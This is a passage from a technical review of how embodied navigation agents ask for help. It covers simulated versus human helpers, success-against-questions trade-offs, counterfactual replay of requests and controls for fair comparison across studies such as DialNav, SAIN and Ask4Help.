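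The guide's estimates were off by about 22 m on average, when the shortest route to the goal was only about 31 m. In the related locating test on the same collection of scanned buildings, choosing a place at random gives an average error of 19 to 21 m, so the guide seems to have been little better than guessing.

The questions were probably much of the problem. Given questions written by people, a locating network of the same kind had an error of 10.7 m in seen buildings and 14.5 m in unseen ones. The trained Navigator's own descriptions could be nearly useless. One generated question placed it in a living room with "a fireplace, a fireplace, and a fireplace". An agent that trains with an ordinary scripted oracle never has to learn to describe where it is when it asks for help.

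*Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* tests a better network for locating the agent within an improved version of the full system. The better network raised success from 50.6% to 58.2% in seen buildings and from 25.7% to 29.1% in unseen ones. The number of exchanges per episode also fell, from 5.6 to 4.7 in seen buildings and from 13.3 to 11.1 in unseen ones. A helper who knows where the agent is can give better directions, so the agent has less need to ask again.

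The Navigator can sometimes reach the goal even when the guide misjudges its location. In one run, the guide got the location wrong, but its answer also described the goal, and the Navigator used that description to find its own way. In another, the guide located the Navigator correctly and gave good directions, but the Navigator failed to follow them. When the helper is unsure where the agent is, describing the target is safer than listing turns, because only the turns depend on the starting point.

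Eleven exchanges per episode would still be far too many for most people. Human Navigators needed fewer than two, and their episodes took eight minutes on average, including the time partners spent waiting for each other. The trained agent asks whenever its confidence falls below 0.9. In unseen buildings, raising this threshold above about 0.5 increased the number of questions but not the success rate, so many of the agent's questions brought no visible benefit. Because a program answered them all, the success rate did not reflect the wasted questions.

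### Language models as simulated helpers

A language model can answer questions without fixed wording, unlike a template, and it is much cheaper than a person. The 2,231 human conversations in *DialNav* cost about $7,500 to collect. A later set of 238,000 artificial conversations supplemented them. To create these, a vision-language model described each place where the Navigator would ask a question, and a language model then turned the descriptions and existing route instructions into questions and answers. The language model's step cost about $400.

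Natural wording doesn't guarantee useful directions. In one test, *DialNav* replaced the trained network that wrote the guide's answers with Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters. The fluency score rose from 6.8 to 9.0 out of 10, but success in buildings seen in training fell from 27.0% to 22.2%. The same model also graded fluency, including that of its own answers. It is small and dates from 2024, so a current model might well give better directions, but a high fluency score wouldn't be evidence that it does.

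The opposite risk is that the helper reveals too much. A language model acting as the helper usually receives the target's identity, its room and the shortest route, and it may volunteer these facts when the agent asks about something else. For example, if the agent asks what colour the cup is, the helper may reply that it is a red one on the kitchen counter, which also tells the agent where to find it. The agent may then seem good at choosing questions when it has only learned that asking any question gets it directions.

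Researchers limit this by controlling what the model receives and what it may pass on. Zhao and colleagues discard target descriptions that name the room or fail to distinguish the target from similar objects. In TANDEM, the helper writes its hints from route images and map data that the agent never receives.

These restrictions control the facts in an answer, but the simulated helper is still prompt and patient. In *Ask to Evolve*, the agent asks through a tool named "ask_human", although in the benchmarks a copy of its own model answers. The agent averages 1.87 interactions per episode, about as few as in *DialNav*'s human conversations. But this doesn't show that the same questions would work with a person who uses different words for the rooms or is busy with something else.

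A more realistic simulated helper would sometimes mistake the agent's location, confuse left with right, answer late, ask a question back or admit that it doesn't know. Human conversations contain enough examples to estimate how often some of these happen. A designer could then vary the rates during training, as Singh and colleagues varied the failure penalty, so that the agent has to judge its helper's reliability from the conversation. *DialNav* likewise argues that an agent should adapt how it asks for help to how reliable its guide is.

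### What happens when people take over

Few agents trained with simulated helpers are then tested with real ones. *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* describes such a test with ten people from the researchers' group. Each completed 20 to 30 episodes, sometimes as the guide and sometimes as the navigator, with a trained program in the other role. The table compares the original *DialNav* system with the improved one in unseen buildings. The figures for programs playing both roles come from the full set of validation tasks.

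| Navigator | Guide | Original system: success (%) | Improved system: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Program | 14.5 | 29.1 |
| Program | Person | 13.6 | 20.0 |
| Person | Program | 14.3 | 44.0 |

The improved Navigator gained almost 15 points with a program as its guide but only about 6 with a person. This may be because the Navigator and the guide program learned from the same conversations, so the Navigator had adapted to the program's way of giving directions. The comparison suggests that the Navigator gains less with human guides, but the samples are too small to establish how much less. The 200 to 300 episodes were spread over eight conditions, so each percentage is based on roughly 25 to 40 episodes, and a success rate of 20% could mean as few as five successes.

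People did much better than the trained Navigator when they followed the improved guide's directions, so a person could use those directions more often than the Navigator could. Participants still rated both programs low for helpfulness. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the improved Navigator 2.24 in unseen buildings, up from 2.16, and the guide 2.52, up from 2.10. The participants belonged to the research group, so they probably understood the task better than most users would.

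Success also fell in *Ask4Help* when people replaced the scripted oracle. They often ended the search too far from the object, a mistake a scripted oracle would not make because it knows the exact success condition.

Human helpers' availability is harder to study in a simulator. In the outdoor trials with the four-legged robot Spot, the busy supervisors ignored some of the learned policy's requests for help. A robot that needs help soon therefore has to allow for the chance that nobody will respond. That chance makes asking less valuable, just as the chance of a harmless wrong answer does.

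A physical robot may also have to ask a bystander who knows nothing about its task. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (2014), by Stefanie Tellex and colleagues, addresses this with a robot that asks in words for physical help. Thomason and colleagues give the example of moving a table leg within the robot's reach. The wording matters because "help me" doesn't tell the bystander which table leg the robot needs or where to put it. A scripted oracle doesn't need this explanation, and neither does a person in a simulator who has just read the instructions.

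## Measuring whether the requests were worth making

Ranking agents by success rate alone favours those that rely heavily on the helper. In the room-rearranging task from *Ask4Help*, the helper working alone succeeded slightly more often than the agent with the learned help-request policy, so the top-ranked system would be the one in which the agent does nothing. Zhao and colleagues raise the same objection in instance navigation, where an agent can improve its success rate by repeatedly asking for directions.

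Scoring agents on a low help rate has the opposite fault, because an agent that never asks gets a perfect score. The learned agent in *Just Ask* almost stopped asking when the penalty for questions was highest. A combined score such as weighted success rate accounts for both successes and questions, but it applies one fixed trade-off between them, which may not suit every user.

### Plotting success against help

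A graph can show success and help separately, with the average number of requests per episode (including failed episodes) on the horizontal axis and the success rate on the vertical axis. Each setting of an agent's penalty for asking, budget, confidence threshold or, for a conformal planner, coverage rate gives one point.

The table lists the points for *SAIN*. The last two columns subtract 1 or 2 percentage points of success for each question.

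| Questions allowed | Questions per episode | Success (%) | At 1 point per question | At 2 points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| One description | 1.00 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.6 |
| One description, up to three confirmations | 1.84 | 17.4 | 15.6 | 13.7 |
| One of each | 2.14 | 22.0 | 19.9 | 17.7 |
| One description, up to three routes | 2.67 | 22.6 | 19.9 | 17.3 |
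| One description, no limit on the others | 4.58 | 25.4 | 20.8 | 16.2 |

The best setting depends on the penalty per question. At 1 point, the agent should ask freely, and at 2 points it should stop after one description. The setting with up to three confirmations is never the best, because it leads to more questions and fewer successes than the description alone.

The two middle settings add little, because a developer can reach any point on the straight line between two settings by picking one of them at random before each episode. An agent that could ask freely in 32% of episodes and got only a description in the rest would average 2.14 questions and succeed about 22.1% of the time, which matches the setting with one question of each kind.

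The trained agent from VL-LN Bench succeeded in 20.2% of episodes with 1.76 questions. *SAIN*'s best result was 5.2 points higher but took more than twice as many questions. On the graph, linear interpolation between *SAIN*'s one-description and unlimited settings gives a success rate of 21.6% at 1.76 questions. With equal help, *SAIN* therefore leads by about 1.4 points, or seven episodes in 500, which could easily be due to chance.

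That comparison is the right one for someone choosing a robot. The gain over the same agent without questions is a more useful measure of the questions themselves, and here *SAIN* did much better. At 1.76 questions its gain is about 10 points, compared with 4.8 for the trained agent. *SAIN* divides this gain by the number of questions, which gives 9.0 points per question for the single description and 3.0 for the unlimited setting. The second figure overstates the value of the later questions because the average includes the large gain from the first. Each question after the first added only about 1.3 points.

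### How much timing added in the towel study

In the unseen buildings tested by Nguyen and colleagues, the success rate was 6.4% without requests, 25.1% with random requests and 34.5% with learned requests. The average distance from the goal at the end of an episode was 11.3 m without requests, 7.1 m with random requests and 5.7 m with learned requests, so random requests account for three-quarters of the improvement in distance.

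How much of the gain comes from help and how much from better timing depends on the reference strategy. If the reference is the agent that asked at every step until its budget ran out, help adds 13.6 points and better timing adds 14.5. Random requests are the fairer reference because they follow no pattern, good or bad.

Even so, the 9.4 points are not purely an effect of timing, because each agent used its own way of asking in both training and testing. During training, the teacher moved the agent for four steps after every request, so the timing of requests determined which parts of a route the agent had to navigate alone. The agent that asked at random probably had to find its own way through more confusing junctions than the agent that asked when it was unsure. The two navigation policies therefore learned from different experience, and one may be better at navigating or at following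 subgoals.

Testing each trained navigation policy with both learned and random requests would separate the effect of request timing from that of training. Suppose the policy trained with learned requests still succeeded 30% of the time when its requests came at random. Timing would then account for 4.5 of the 9.4 points, and the difference in training for the other 4.9. Nguyen and colleagues didn't run this test. *Ask4Help* uses a frozen navigator, so differences in the navigator's training can't explain its learned request policy's lead over random requests.

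The agents in the towel study may also have received different amounts of help. They had the same budget, but an agent that stops early never reaches the later steps randomly chosen for requests. The main results don't include the number of requests each agent made.

### Replaying an episode with and without the answer

Averages can hide requests that did harm. When *SAIN* could ask freely, it succeeded in 127 of 500 episodes, up from 58. But it also stopped without ever having come within 3 m of the target in 191 episodes, up from 106. It might have completed some of those episodes if it hadn't asked.

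A more direct test is to save the simulation just before a request, including the agent's position, its memory and the steps it has left. The experimenter then runs the rest of the episode several times with the answer and several times without it. The gain from the request is

$$\hat{g} = \bar{U}_{\text{ask}} - \bar{U}_{\text{continue}},$$

where each $\bar{U}$ is the average result over its set of runs. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, this is an estimate of $p_1 - p_0$ in the basic rule for asking.

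In an invented example, the agent looking for a towel asks for help three times. Each request carries a penalty of 0.1, and the experimenter runs 20 continuations of each kind.

| Where the agent asked | Original episode | Successes with the answer | Successes without it | Gain | Gain minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar hallway | Succeeded | 14 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen door | Succeeded | 19 | 19 | 0 | −0.10 |
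| Dining room | Failed | 6 | 9 | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The agent found the towel after asking at the kitchen door, but it would almost certainly have found it without asking. In the dining room, it tended to misread the answer and did worse than it would have alone. Although two of the three requests came before a success, the average gain is 0.05 per request, which is less than the penalty.

Twenty runs of each kind are too few to judge a single request. The gain of 0.30 in the hallway has a standard error of about 0.15, and reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 180 runs of each kind. Replaying hundreds of different requests a few times each is a more efficient way to judge a policy as a whole.

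The experimenter also has to decide what "without the answer" means. In *CLEAT*, which trains text agents to ask clarifying questions, an agent that doesn't ask now can still ask later, so the gain measures the value of asking this question at this moment. If the agent would ask the same thing one step later, the gain will be close to zero even if the information is essential. Forbidding all further questions would instead measure the value of getting any help at all.

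For question answering, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) removes only the user's reply from the conversation and measures how much this lowers the probability a frozen language model assigns to the correct answer. With a robot, this could be misleading. The agent in the towel study receives a record that it has just asked, and in training that record always came with a subgoal, so a request with no reply might disrupt its behavior. This method also can't detect missed opportunities to ask, because it scores only questions that the agent asked. To find missed opportunities, the experimenter has to replay moments when the agent didn't ask and give it an answer.

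Such tests seem to be rare for embodied agents. The nearest example is from Jiang and colleagues, who replayed 40 situations with and without a person's help, but measured explored area instead of success. Zhao and colleagues show one pair of runs with the same start and target. The version without questions searched several rooms in the wrong wing, while the full agent asked one route question at a junction and turned towards the correct wing. This is a single chosen episode, and the two runs had already separated before the question, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the answer.

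*CLEAT* makes the comparison systematically, but mainly to train its agents, and simulated users answer the questions. The results suggest that measured gain is a better guide than information alone. In all six test settings, agents did better when the researchers used estimated gain, rather than estimated information gain, to choose which questions to try in training. In two of the six, choosing by information was worse than having no guidance. Lin and colleagues define the same difference in outcomes for language-model agents in general, but note that researchers have no standard benchmarks for it or standard way to estimate it.

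### Scoring requests by the uncertainty they remove

Zhang and colleagues judged requests in their AI2-THOR kitchens by how much each one reduced uncertainty about the target's position. For the agent that always had a helper during training, a request lowered their measure of uncertainty by an average of 22.2 in familiar kitchens, compared with 15.6 for a movement. In new kitchens, the figures were 7.6 and 6.7.

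They also counted three kinds of poor request:

- Consecutive requests, which immediately follow another.
- Vapid requests, made when less than 10% of the initial uncertainty remains.
- Insignificant requests, which lower the uncertainty by less than 2.

This agent hardly ever asked twice in a row, but 58–71% of its requests were vapid and 74–94% were insignificant, depending on the kitchens and objects. In familiar kitchens, 80% were insignificant. If the average reduction in uncertainty of 22.2 covers the same requests, the other 20% must have lowered it by an average of more than 100 each, producing nearly all of the total reduction.

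Zhang and colleagues attribute these high shares partly to the measure's assumption of perfect memory. The measure also does not account for whether the agent can act on the answer or whether the episode succeeds. A request made just before the agent stops may count as vapid because the target's position is nearly certain, yet it could keep the agent from stopping at a tomato instead of an apple.

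The results in new kitchens show how far the measure can depart from success.

| Helper in training | Steps spent asking (%) | Average drop in uncertainty per request | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always present | 42.1 | 7.6 | 71.4 |
| Present in 75% of episodes | 19.3 | 21.2 | 50.1 |
| Present in 25% of episodes | 17.1 | 15.6 | 35.7 |

The agent whose requests were least informative on average succeeded most often. It asked more than twice as often as the others, which probably lowered its average, and it had more practice using the answers. Scoring agents by the average informativeness of their requests favours those that ask rarely, as does scoring them by how low their help rate is.

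### Controls for a fair comparison

| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| An agent that never asks | Requests that make no difference or do harm |
| An agent that asks whenever it can | Not knowing how much the help could add |
| An agent that asks equally often at random | Crediting timing with the benefit of help itself |
| The same information given at the start | Crediting questions with the benefit of a fuller instruction |
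| Equal budgets | An agent that wins only by using more help |
| Unseen buildings | Knowledge of particular places |
| Repeated training runs | One lucky or unlucky run |
| The helper's time as well as the number of questions | A few questions that take a long time to answer |

An agent that never asks for help can do better than one that asks. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a language model has to work out which object someone means. Without further training, it asked in the wrong episodes and earned less reward than it would have by never asking.

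The agent used for comparison also has to be trained to work alone. When Zhang and colleagues took the helper away from an agent that had come to depend on it, success in familiar kitchens fell by 66 points. But the agent's real advantage with the helper, over an agent that had never had one, was only about 36 points.

Giving an agent the same information at the start is difficult. Zhao and colleagues conclude from TANDEM's lead over the version without questions that even complete information can't replace well-chosen questions. But the description they gave that version contained no directions, which the full agent could request. Directions from a junction halfway along the route would be of little use at the start, so a fairer test would also give the version without questions as many route hints as the full agent receives, at random moments.

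Repeated runs should include training, because two agents trained the same way can turn out differently. Across five runs in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, the reward ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 after an early stage of training, though all five reached about 0.94 by the end.

The number of questions is a poor guide to the helper's time. Suppose directions take 20 seconds to give and a confirmation takes 5. A robot that asks for directions three times uses a minute of the helper's time, while one that asks for five confirmations uses 25 seconds but interrupts more often. A comparison should therefore record both the number of interruptions and the helper's time. That time has to be measured in trials with people, because a scripted oracle answers instantly.
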